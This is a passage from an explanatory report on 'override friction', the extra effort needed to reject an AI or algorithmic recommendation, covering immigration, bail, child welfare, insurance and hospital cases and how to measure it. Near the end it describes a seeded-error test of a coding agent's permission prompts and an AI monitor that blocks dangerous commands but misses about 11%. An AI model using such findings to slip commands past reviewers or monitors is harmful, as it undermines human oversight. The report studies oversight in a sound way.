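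The biology result also shows how friction can affect cases its designers did not intend. Participants became less willing to consult an AI that was much better at biology than they were. Their accuracy did not measurably fall, but a small loss would have been hard to detect in a group of this size. The experiment also measured whether people looked at the AI's answers, which is not the same as whether they accepted wrong ones.

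### Learning from the reasons people give

An explanation box can be useful even if it doesn't improve the decision at hand, provided somebody uses what people write. A hospital could act on some of the reasons that Poly and colleagues collected. Some doctors overrode a warning because the patient's medication list was out of date or the allergy record was wrong, and staff can correct those errors. Others wrote that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, so the software could check earlier prescriptions before displaying the warning. "Will monitor", one of the most common reasons, is much less informative, and some doctors selected "other" and wrote nothing.

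In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose using overrides to train the AI. Their company, Altitude, works on AI for managing chronic diseases. They argue that an expert's override is valuable data, especially if the expert also records what they did instead and the patient's outcome is later available to the system.

Clinicians override good recommendations as well as bad ones. In an example from the paper, the AI recommends a drug for heart failure. An experienced doctor rejects it because the patient's potassium is too high, which is a reason to doubt the recommendation. A nurse practitioner rejects it because he has never started a patient on the drug and would rather refer the patient to a cardiologist. That is a reason to give him more support. If 35 out of 50 clinicians override for the second reason, an AI that counts each override as evidence against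 the drug will stop recommending it, even though the recommendation was correct.

Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They propose that the system estimate each clinician's skill from patterns of behaviour, because clinicians don't normally say whether an override came from judgement or confidence. They have not yet published results, so it isn't clear how well the estimates would work.

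Asking clinicians for a reason would provide some of those labels, but the extra effort would distort the data. An officer who has to write twenty words will mostly record the disagreements she is sure about, so developers will hear least about the errors that are hardest to recognise. She is also unlikely to write that she lacked confidence. An office could avoid much of this distortion by asking for reasons in a random tenth of all decisions, including acceptances. Officers then couldn't avoid the form by accepting a recommendation, and developers would learn why people had accepted recommendations that later proved wrong.

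### When a higher cost is defensible

The case for making overrides harder depends on the overrides that the extra cost would prevent. Let q be the share of those that would have been right. As before, B is the benefit of correcting an error and H the harm of a wrong override, but now for everyone affected. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, the extra cost does more good than harm when

(1 − q) × H > q × B

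which is the same as

q < H / (B + H)

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, making overrides harder helps only when q, the share of prevented overrides that would have been right, is below half. The housing office in the earlier example narrowly misses this limit, because 16 of the first 29 overrides that the officer gave up would have corrected an error. If a missed error is five times as bad as a wrong override, the limit falls to one in six. If a wrong override is five times as bad as a missed error, the limit rises to five in six, and the housing office's form would be worthwhile. In the antibiotics trial, q was close to zero, well below the limit.

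An organisation cannot work out q from its override rate, or even from the average quality of its overrides. Friction first prevents the overrides people are least sure about, and these may be better or worse than the rest. The most direct way to find out is a seeded-error test that compares the overrides people make with and without the extra step.

A good requirement also takes less effort when the override is justified. An officer who has found the back payment on the payslip can explain the override quickly, while one with a vague suspicion will struggle to write a reason. Copying out a reference number would take both equally long, so it would do less to separate good overrides from bad ones. Written reasons are still an imperfect filter, because some sound judgements are hard to put into words and a fluent writer can justify a bad override.

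The requirement should be narrow enough that people don't learn to ignore it. The near hard stop in Pennsylvania applied to one pair of drugs with a well-established danger, whereas the blood clot warning in London interrupted every prescription. Organisations could also vary the requirement by reviewer. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy suits all judges, because the best ones improve on the algorithm and most do not. But an employer would need reliable evidence about each person's past overrides, which the bail study shows is difficult to obtain.

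When waiting can do harm, the interface should let people override first and explain afterwards. The Pennsylvania doctors could have placed urgent orders at once and justified them later, if the software had allowed it. The same applies to an AI agent that is about to delete a folder. Stopping it unnecessarily usually wastes a few minutes, but failing to stop it may lose the files for good, so the stop button should work immediately. If the company wants an explanation, the software can ask for one before the agent resumes.

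The balance can also change after the organisation sets the requirement. The Pennsylvania ethics board discovered the delays because someone was checking what happened to patients as well as whether doctors obeyed the warning. AI systems need this check more than fixed rules do, because suppliers update them. An explanation box that mostly prevents wrong overrides while the AI fails in 2% of cases could, with no change to the form, prevent many justified ones if an update raises the failure rate to 10%.

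## How do workplace rules raise the cost of overriding?

An explanation box is part of the software, but the employer decides whether staff must fill it in, who reads it and what happens to people who use it often. Employers can also make overriding harder without changing the interface, for instance by requiring a supervisor's approval or judging staff on how closely they follow a prediction.

### Accepting and rejecting a recommendation in IPIC

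The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool in immigration enforcement. IPIC searches case records and recommends which action an official should consider next. It applies fixed rules that include or exclude cases with certain features, and managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities. IPIC is therefore more like a hospital's prescribing warnings than a language model, but the official faces the same choice as the housing officer.

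Privacy International, a charity that campaigns against surveillance, spent a year requesting documents about IPIC. The Home Office released its training materials after the charity complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in Britain. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes the materials, and the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the account the Home Office gave it. The following description of the two paths draws on both documents.

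| | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| **What the official decides** | The action is appropriate | The action is not appropriate |
| **Explanation** | None | Required |
| **Time in which the official can change the answer** | Shorter | Longer |
| **What remains to be done** | Enter the action in the main casework system | Nothing, if the case needs no other action |

Inside IPIC, rejecting a recommendation clearly takes more work than accepting it. But as the last row shows, accepting does not start the action, which officials must enter separately in the casework system. If that takes longer than writing the explanation for a rejection, rejecting could be the quicker way to finish with a case, as it was with the blood clot warning during ward rounds in London. Entering the action also gives officials another chance to notice a mistake, although someone who has already accepted the recommendation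 may just copy it across.

The difference in revision times is harder to interpret. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* treats it as a push towards acceptance, but does not give the length of either period. Suppose an official accepts a recommendation on Monday and on Thursday finds a letter showing that it was wrong. If her answer has already locked, she has to correct the mistake some other way, though she could still have changed a rejection. The shorter period for changing an acceptance therefore makes late overrides harder. But the longer period for changing a rejection might reassure an official who is unsure whether to reject. The training materials do not show which effect is larger.

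### The Home Office's position and the complaint

The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation if they think the action is inappropriate. It also said that a person reviews every recommendation before a decision affects a migrant, and that "There are no targets on levels of accept and rejects."

In November 2024 the Commissioner accepted most of this account, including the encouragement to reject recommendations, citing the redacted user guides. However, the case was about whether the Home Office could withhold the rest of the documents under freedom of information law, and the Commissioner decided that it could because the details might help people evade immigration controls. The notice does not assess how carefully officials review recommendations, and the statement about targets appears only in the Home Office's background information.

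Even if that statement is correct, an office with no quota for acceptances may still expect each official to clear a certain number of cases a day. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs" and asks what would stop officials from approving recommendations automatically when rejecting them takes more work.

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO, arguing that IPIC's "design nudges" breach the requirement to process personal data fairly, and that human review is so weak that some decisions may count as fully automated. The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office uses in quarterly reviews of migrants who wear GPS ankle tags. According to Privacy International, reviewers can only accept or reject that tool's recommendation, typically to keep the tag or to move the person to a device that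 is not fitted to the body. An official who wanted a third option would have to pursue it outside the tool.

Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make them comply with the law. Greenberg, in *Home Office’s Use of Algorithms in Immigration Called Into Question*, reported that the ICO would investigate, but no decision appears to have followed by early December 2026. The charity's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, sets out the legal claims but gives no outcome. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group, still lists the tool among the systems that the immigration service is trialling or using.

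The documents show that officials must take an extra step in IPIC, writing an explanation, to reject a recommendation, but not that this step changes any decisions. Measuring its effect would require knowing how often IPIC is wrong, how often officials reject its recommendation when it is, and how both rates compare with those for a version that requires no explanation. The hospital trials of required reasons make an effect plausible, but they don't show how large it would be for immigration officials, who may find the explanation trivial or may dread writing it.

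### A correction with nowhere to go

The ICO did reprimand the Home Office in November 2026, but over a different system, the border control platform Helios, which went live on 2 October 2024. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (ICO, 2026) describes how inaccurate records led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. No AI recommendation was involved, so correcting a Helios record is not an override as defined here. The case is still useful because the obstacles to correcting records came almost entirely from how the Home Office organised the work.

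Before Helios, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. After its introduction, only the owner of the original data could change a record, and border staff had no dedicated system for reporting errors to that owner. Managers had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports. The ICO found that this made it virtually impossible to supply the information needed for a correction, since a report has to identify the person whose record is wrong.

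From 2 to 11 October, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office acknowledged that other staff may not have reported errors because they did not know how. It introduced a temporary reporting system on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch.

Timing clicks would not have helped here, because there was no correction button. The 87 requests show that people tried, but not how many noticed an error and gave up.

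### A presumption that a judge must give reasons to reject

Laws can also make overriding harder. In 2011, Kentucky passed House Bill 463, which required judges to consider a risk assessment when making bail decisions. The assessment used a points system to classify defendants as low, moderate or high risk. The law presumed that low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would be released without money bail, and a judge who decided otherwise had to give a reason.

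Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that bail decisions changed substantially after the law took effect, but judges gradually returned to their old habits. The number of people released before trial rose only slightly. The requirement to give a reason stayed in force but influenced decisions less over time, perhaps because judges learned which reasons would be accepted and writing a few words became routine.

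In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the presumption for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate rose to a little over 25% for Black defendants and more than 35% for white defendants, according to *Wired*'s report on Albright's research. Judges had to give a reason for overriding in either case, so that requirement alone cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap arose because judges in different places responded differently to the law.

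In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk prediction by comparing cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects a judge's reputation. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, she can point out that she followed the recommendation.

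If that is right, the law raised override friction mainly by making it safer for judges to accept the recommendation, and the 40% does not measure the effect of the required reason alone. Testing that effect would require two groups of judges who receive the same recommendation, with only one group required to explain departures.

### A supervisor's approval

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to predict how likely the child is to end up in care. For the highest scores, county policy requires an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

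The approval guards against leaving a child in danger without an investigation, a mistake the county especially wants to avoid. But an unnecessary investigation also does harm, and a worker who thinks the score is too high now has to persuade someone else.

For a time, a software fault made the tool display some wrong scores, which made it possible to test whether workers would override them. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers did. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could not see the correct score, so they must have relied on other information, such as the call itself or the family's records.

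The approval rule therefore did not stop people from correcting the tool, though it may have prevented some corrections. The study cannot rule this out because it did not compare the same cases with and without the rule. Interviews in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami et al., 2022) suggest that organisational pressures and incentives were among the factors that affected how much workers relied on the tool.

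How much an approval rule discourages people depends on what they expect the supervisor to do. In the earlier threshold example, the benefit of correcting an error and the harm of a wrong override were both 10. Suppose asking for approval puts a burden of 2 on the officer, measured on the same scale. If the supervisor always agrees, she should ask when she is more than 60% sure that the AI is wrong. If the supervisor turns down half of all requests at random, the burden is the same but each request is half as likely to lead to an override, so her threshold rises to 70%.

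A supervisor with good judgement has the opposite effect. If the supervisor approved every justified request and refused every mistaken one, the officer would never make a wrong override. She would lose only 2 by asking, so asking would be worthwhile whenever she was more than 20% sure of an error. No real supervisor is that reliable, but the calculation shows that a second opinion can encourage people to voice weak doubts, provided they trust it. The same approval button could therefore increase or reduce corrections, depending on who reviews the requests.

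The wait for a supervisor's answer also varies. An officer whose supervisor sits at the next desk may get an answer in a minute, while an officer who shares a supervisor with 29 others may have to leave the file open until the afternoon and then remember what was wrong with it.

### Targets tied to a prediction

The most serious allegations about workplace pressure concern naviHealth, which is owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. Its nH Predict tool estimates how long patients will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance within the US public health programme for older people.

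Citing internal documents and former employees, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news site STAT in November 2023 that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the tool predicted, and later within 1%. They also reported that employees who departed from the predictions could be disciplined or fired.

Suppose a coordinator is responsible for 40 patients, the tool predicts a 20-day stay for each, and the company applies the target to the total of 800 days. A 3% margin allows 24 extra days, and a 1% margin allows 8. If one patient needs ten more days than predicted, supporting the longer stay uses less than half of the 3% margin but exceeds the 1% margin. Under the 1% margin, the coordinator would then have to shorten other patients' stays or miss the target.

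An explanation box takes about as long to fill in on the tenth override as on the first. With a target, however, the first override may have no consequences for the coordinator, while a later one puts her job at risk. Two patients with identical needs could get different decisions because one arrived after the allowance had run out.

In the same month, families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Very few patients appealed, and those with strong cases were probably more likely to, so the tool was not necessarily wrong 90% of the time.

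UnitedHealth replied that the lawsuit had no merit. It said the tool does not make coverage decisions, which depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and only helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. This reply addresses who makes the final decision, but not whether targets influenced the staff who prepared the cases.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue two, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that goes with a contract. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. Whatever the outcome, targets can be treated as a barrier to overriding, because any employer that ties pay or job security to a prediction gives staff a reason to follow it. How often staff at naviHealth followed predictions for that reason, and what harm this did to patients, remains in dispute.

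### What the screen leaves out

Timing only what happens on the screen would miss some of what affects the choice to override in these workplaces. In IPIC, an auditor could time the explanation but might miss the work that follows an acceptance in another system. In Kentucky, giving a reason might take seconds, and the screen would not show the protection a judge gains from following the recommendation. In Allegheny County, the auditor could see a request for approval but would have to keep timing until the answer came. At naviHealth, if the allegations are correct, the largest burden would have no screen element of its own.

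Timing overrides with a stopwatch would also not detect later changes to workplace rules. An employer can tighten a target from 3% to 1% by email, without a software update that would prompt anyone to test the system again.

Many of these costs do leave written evidence elsewhere, though it is rarely all in one place.

| Source of the cost | What an auditor could read | What usually goes unrecorded |
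|---|---|---|
| **Required explanation** | User guides and the explanations themselves | Doubts that the official dropped to avoid writing |
| **Legal presumption** | The law and any reasons the court recorded | How far a judge accepted the recommendation to avoid blame |
| **Supervisor's approval** | The policy, and the time and result of each request | Requests that staff never made, and informal advice not to bother |
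| **Targets and discipline** | Target documents, performance reviews and warning letters | Spoken warnings and fear of dismissal |

Workplace rules are generally easier to find than their effects. An auditor can read in a policy that overriding requires a signature, but the overrides that the policy prevented look like ordinary acceptances in the log. A file full of well-argued explanations for overrides could come from an office where people challenge the software freely, or from one where they do so only when they are certain.

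These documents are also hard to obtain. Privacy International needed a year and a complaint to get the IPIC guides, and the Home Office still redacted parts of them. Journalists made the naviHealth targets public. An auditor who receives only the software and its logs would have no reason to suspect that such documents existed, and would have to ask the employer specifically for staff guidance and performance targets.

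Interviews can fill some of the gaps, especially with former employees who no longer fear the consequences of speaking. They are less reliable on how often something happened, because people remember the override that got them into trouble better than the dozens that nobody commented on.

Keeping more detailed records can discourage overrides, as the Polish employment offices illustrate. If an auditor asks for the names of people who override the AI, and line managers can see the list, the audit adds to the pressure against overriding that it is meant to measure. The employer could reduce this added pressure by giving the auditor coded identities and keeping the key from anyone who decides on pay or promotion.

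## Which measurements capture override friction, and which do not?

The most direct measure of override friction is how much longer it takes to reject a recommendation than to accept one. Most existing measurements record what people did, such as how often they rejected the AI's recommendations or how many of its errors they caught. Those results matter more to an applicant than the length of an override form, but they depend on the AI, the cases and the reviewer as well as the interface.

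### Timing the two paths

The simplest measurement is a count of steps. In the housing office, accepting takes one click. Rejecting takes four clicks and 120 key presses, assuming the officer clicks "reject", picks a reason from the list that appears, clicks in the text box, types and submits. Ancker and colleagues counted this way when they compared 9 and 24 clicks and keystrokes for opioid prescriptions. But a count treats all steps alike, even though moving a mouse to a button takes about four times as long as pressing a key.

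The keystroke-level model, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980, assigns a standard time to each kind of step. An analyst lists every action a practised user would take, adds a short pause wherever the user has to think, and sums the times. The analyst can do this before the software is built. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) gives 0.28 seconds for an average typist to press a key, 1.1 seconds to point the mouse, 0.2 to click and 0.4 to move a hand between mouse and keyboard. The original figure for a mental pause was 1.35 seconds.

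| Step | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Decide, then point and click** | 2.65 s | 2.65 s |
| **Find a reason and click it** | – | 2.65 s |
| **Click in the text box** | – | 1.3 s |
| **Move to the keyboard, type 120 characters and move back** | – | 34.4 s |
| **Check the form and click "submit"** | – | 2.65 s |
| **Total** | **2.65 s** | **43.65 s** |

Rejecting takes 41 seconds longer than accepting, or about 16 times as long. Typing accounts for most of the difference. Using the slightly shorter mental pause that Kieras recommends, 1.2 seconds, would change the difference by only 0.3 seconds.

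Typing speed matters much more. Kieras's times for one key press range from 0.12 seconds for an expert to 1.2 seconds for someone who doesn't know the keyboard. On the same form, rejecting would take about 22 seconds longer than accepting for the expert, and two and a half minutes longer for the slowest typist. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore assume the same typist for both, while an office measuring the burden on its own staff should use their actual speeds.

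The 41 seconds do not include composing the explanation. The model's mental pause covers routine thinking, such as finding an item on the screen, and Kieras excludes long or creative thought. He suggests imagining that the user has already worked out what to enter and written it on a yellow pad, so the officer in the table is, in effect, copying her explanation from the pad. If she needs another 30 seconds to put the payslip error into words, friction is 71 seconds, but only a test with real officers could show how long this step takes.

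The model also leaves out mistakes and unfamiliarity. In one of Kieras's examples, dragging a file to the bin takes an experienced user 5.9 seconds and a new user, who checks every step, 12.6 seconds. An officer who accepts 90 files out of 100 gets much more practice at accepting than at rejecting, so the model will tend to underestimate friction where overrides are rare.

People also find shortcuts. If the officer pastes the same explanation into every form, the difference falls from 41 seconds to about 8. An analyst should watch some real overrides before deciding which steps to time.

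When an override needs a supervisor's approval, the officer's working time and the applicant's waiting time should be measured separately. For example, the officer might spend two minutes on the request, while the applicant waits three hours for the supervisor's answer.

### Why the difference and the ratio can disagree

The difference and the ratio can rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose a second housing office makes officers enter the applicant's income before either button works, so that accepting takes 60 seconds and rejecting takes 120. The difference is 60 seconds, more than the first office's 41, but the ratio is 2, compared with 16. The second office has more friction as defined here, because an officer who doubts a recommendation has to spend an extra minute to reject it.

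Small changes to the accept button can also distort the ratio. If a keyboard shortcut cut the time to accept from 2.65 seconds to 1.63, the ratio would rise from 16 to 27, although the difference between the two times would grow by only one second. A ten-second delay on both buttons would reduce the ratio to about 4, although the difference would stay the same. If a recommendation takes effect when the officer does nothing, accepting takes no time and the ratio cannot be calculated. Publishing both path times avoids these problems because readers can then calculate whichever figure they need.

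### Timing people at work

Software logs can show how long people actually take. In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) analysed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. They measured dwell time, the time from when an alert appears until the clinician closes it. The table gives the medians.

| How the clinician closed the alert | Inpatients | Outpatients |
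|---|---|---|
| **Accepted it** | 2.2 s | 3.5 s |
| **Cancelled or exited** | 2.5 s | 3.1 s |
| **Changed an order** | 3.1 s | 3.4 s |
| **Typed a response or chose one from a menu** | 7.1 s | 6.0 s |

Cancelling an alert took 0.3 seconds longer than accepting it for inpatients and 0.4 seconds less for outpatients, so a plain dismissal had almost no friction. Alerts that required a response stayed open for several seconds longer, but the response may not account for all of that gap. Safety alerts were more likely to require a response, and clinicians may have read them more carefully.

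The times are so short that clinicians may not have read the alerts at all. Under the keystroke-level model, just deciding on a button and clicking it takes 2.65 seconds, longer than the median inpatient acceptance. Elias and colleagues suspect that many clinicians closed alerts out of habit, but can't rule out that people recognised a familiar message and processed it quickly. When the clinics introduced a new alert about high blood pressure, the median dwell time fell from 10 seconds to 6 by the third month. Clinicians could have become more efficient, less attentive or both.

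An average can also hide a heavy burden on a few people. The median clinician spent 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts, but the busiest 5% saw about 41% of the alerts and spent an average of 13 minutes a month on them.

The gap between accepted and rejected cases is even harder to interpret in an office where people review whole files. Suppose the log shows that officers spend an average of one minute on files they accept and four on files they reject. The form may account for 41 seconds of the three-minute difference. Officers could be spending the rest composing the explanation or reading more of the file, or rejected files could take longer because officers tend to dispute complicated cases.

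Recording when the officer clicks "accept" or "reject" would help separate the time she spends mostly reading and deciding from the time after the click, which she spends mostly on the form, including any composing she does on the screen. The median time after "reject" minus the median time after "accept" is an observed version of the keystroke-level difference.

The same log could show overrides that officers start and then abandon. If an officer clicks "reject", sees the text box, goes back and accepts, friction may have changed her decision, or she may have reread the file and realised that the AI was right. The share of started overrides that end in acceptance is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't count officers who never click "reject" because they remember the text box.

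*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* separately measures how long clinicians spend completing an alert and how long they spend postponing it. Both measures are per patient visit, so they can include time spent on an alert that keeps coming back. An analyst who timed only the first click would miss most of the time spent on a one-click override that has to be repeated five times.

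### Measuring how far people follow the AI

The override rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong, so two offices can have the same rate and very different friction. In this hypothetical example, each office reviews 100 recommendations.

| | Rejecting takes one click | Rejecting requires the form |
|---|---|---|
| **Override friction** | 0 s | 41 s |
| **Wrong recommendations** | 10 | 20 |
| **Errors corrected** | 9 | 10 |
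| **Wrong overrides** | 1 | 0 |
| **Override rate** | 10% | 10% |
| **Missed errors** | 1 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

The first office misses a tenth of the AI's errors and the second misses half, but a manager who saw only the override rates would conclude that the two offices were equally willing to challenge the AI. Even this difference in missed errors doesn't prove that the form is responsible, since the second office's AI may make subtler mistakes.

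Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, a 2026 framework for measuring AI's influence on decisions, identify another weakness of agreement rates. An officer who would have refused an application anyway and one who changed her mind because of the AI both count as agreeing with it. To tell them apart, researchers ask for an answer before the advice and another afterwards. They can then calculate

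switch fraction = changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement

Suppose the officer initially disagrees with the AI on 50 files and switches to its answer on 22. Her switch fraction is 44%, but this does not show whether she was right to switch. Campagner and colleagues describe two measures by Schemmer and colleagues that take the correct answer into account. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse.

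RAIR = switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

RSR = correct answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

If the officer was wrong on 30 of the 50 files and switched on 18 of them, her RAIR is 0.6. If she was right on the other 20 and kept her answer on 16, her RSR is 0.8. A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both. Berger and colleagues' estimates correspond to a RAIR of 0.34 and an RSR of 0.80.

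RSR is the more relevant of the two to override friction, because it measures how often people keep a correct answer when the AI disagrees. If a new explanation box led the officer to give up four more of her correct answers, her RSR would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. But a more persuasive AI could cause the same fall without any change to the form.

All these measures require the answer a person gives before seeing the AI's, which many workplaces never collect. An office could start asking for it, but the scores would then describe a process in which people answer first, not the office's usual screen, which shows the AI's answer first.

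For numerical judgements, researchers often use weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the officer estimates an applicant's monthly income at £1,800, the AI says £2,400, and she settles on £2,100. She has moved £300 of the £600 difference towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way on average, and a study of AI-assisted cancer risk assessments in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way.

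The formula fails if the officer's first estimate already matches the AI's, because the denominator is zero. It can also give values outside 0 to 1. If she lowers her estimate to £1,500 after seeing the AI's higher figure, the weight is −0.5. Many researchers change such values to 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted. Another version divides the size of the person's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. It always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved towards the advice or away from it. The officer would score 0.25 for moving down to £1,500 and also for moving up to £1,950.

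Weight of advice is not very informative for yes-or-no decisions, where a person who disagrees can only switch completely or not at all. It can also combine the effects of friction and persuasion. If the final screen opens with the AI's £2,400 already filled in, a high weight may partly reflect the effort of replacing that figure.

Campagner and colleagues add an influence index, which is people's agreement with the AI in their final answers minus their agreement with it in their first answers. They applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The index was highest for X-rays, at 0.27. In the MRI study, the odds that clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds that they switched to the right one. The framework's term for this is self-anchoring bias, but an interface that made answers slow to change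 could produce the same figure.

### Planting errors

In a seeded-error test, the organisers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can calculate

catch rate = planted errors that reviewers reject ÷ planted errors that reviewers see

They also need the wrong override rate.

One of the largest recent tests involved Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. But when Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

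These rates don't show that prompts are harder to reject than plans. Most commands are probably routine and safe, while a plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to ask for changes. Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many people approve by reflex. That is plausible, but people who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were objectionable.

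The approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have turned off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Users who stop reviewing commands altogether no longer count toward the override rate.

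Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how often people notice danger. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

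Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the planted command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had seen at least 50 prompts. Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI checks each command and blocks those that look harmful. It blocked 89% of the same planted commands.

With more than 1,000 testers, chance is unlikely to have moved the overall catch rate by more than about two percentage points. Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, which is a bigger gap in the results. If they did so 3% of the time, like ordinary users, their d′ would be about 0.8, meaning they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but not well. If they rejected 13.6% of safe commands, the same rate as for dangerous ones, their d′ would be zero and they would have been guessing.

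The fall from 17% to 5% probably reflects habit or fatigue, since nothing suggests that rejecting became harder during a session. It may also partly reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not state whether the dangerous command's timing was random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing it could have been those who clicked through fastest.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many key presses it took to approve or reject a prompt, or what testers had to do after a rejection. Even if both answers took one key press, rejecting could be more trouble, because the agent might then stop and leave the tester to find another way to finish the task. The study did not vary this effort, so we can't tell from the 13.6% how many more commands testers would have caught if rejecting had been easier.

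Anthropic used the result to justify showing people fewer prompts. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code subscriptions from 14 August 2026. The test gives good reason to doubt that people protect themselves well by approving a long series of routine commands. The change also suits Anthropic commercially, since by its own count business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase).

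In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour. Willison also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past auto mode, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, so it still matters how hard those changes are to reject. A test with two versions of the rejection step could measure this.

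Seeded errors can also work on a small scale. *Measuring What Matters* (Nkoom, 2026) proposes a test for AI tools that help people find a home. A participant says they don't want a property with a homeowners' association, and the AI recommends one anyway. If fewer than 60% of participants override the recommendation, the designers should improve the AI's explanations before launch. The paper doesn't show how it arrived at the 60% threshold. With the 24 participants it recommends, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points, so a team could easily pass or fail by luck.

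Nkoom also recommends tracking how often people reject the AI's suggestions and how long they take to find a home they like. The framework does not measure how long rejecting a suggestion takes. Without that measurement, a team that failed the 60% test might rewrite the AI's explanations when the problem was a hard-to-find "not this type" button.

### Varying the cost at random

To find out how much friction matters, researchers have to change it while keeping the AI and the mix of cases the same. They can randomly assign officers to two versions of the rejection step, plant the same errors in both, and calculate

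extra missed errors per second = (M₂ − M₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

Here M₁ and M₂ are the missed error rates with the two versions, and t₁ and t₂ are their friction in seconds. Suppose officers miss 38% of the planted errors when rejecting takes no longer than accepting, and 46% when the form adds 41 seconds. The form then raises the missed error rate by about 0.2 percentage points per second of friction. The researchers should make the same calculation for wrong overrides.

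Comparing two versions gives only the average effect over the whole range. Most of the harm could come from the first second, if people dislike any extra step, or it could begin only when the form is long enough that they stop reading files. Testing several lengths, such as 0, 10, 20 and 40 seconds, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

The kind of work an override requires matters, as well as the time it takes. A blank waiting screen would isolate the effect of delay better than the typed corrections that Beck and colleagues randomly assigned. However, the result might not apply to written explanations, which people may dislike for reasons other than delay.

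Officers also need to know what rejecting will involve before they decide. If the form appears at random, and only after an officer clicks "reject", it can make her abandon that override, but it can't discourage her from reading the file, which she has already read. In a real office, she would know about the form and might stop looking for errors. Researchers could reproduce this by giving each officer the same version of the interface for several weeks.

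Such an experiment would need about 600 planted errors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 38% to 46% at the usual 5% significance level. If each officer saw ten errors, it would take at least 60 officers per version, and probably more because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. Detecting a rise of two points would take about sixteen times as many errors.

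In an office that handles real applications, randomly removing steps from an existing form would be safer than adding new ones. Someone would also have to stop any planted error from reaching an applicant. No published experiment appears to have estimated how many more errors people miss for each added second when they review an AI's recommendations.

### Checklists and frameworks

Hospitals have had checklists for designing warnings for more than a decade. I-MeDeSA, an American checklist for warnings about drug interactions, has 26 yes-or-no questions on nine design principles. Three questions are about corrective actions, which relate to how a clinician can respond to the warning. The others cover features such as colour, placement and wording.

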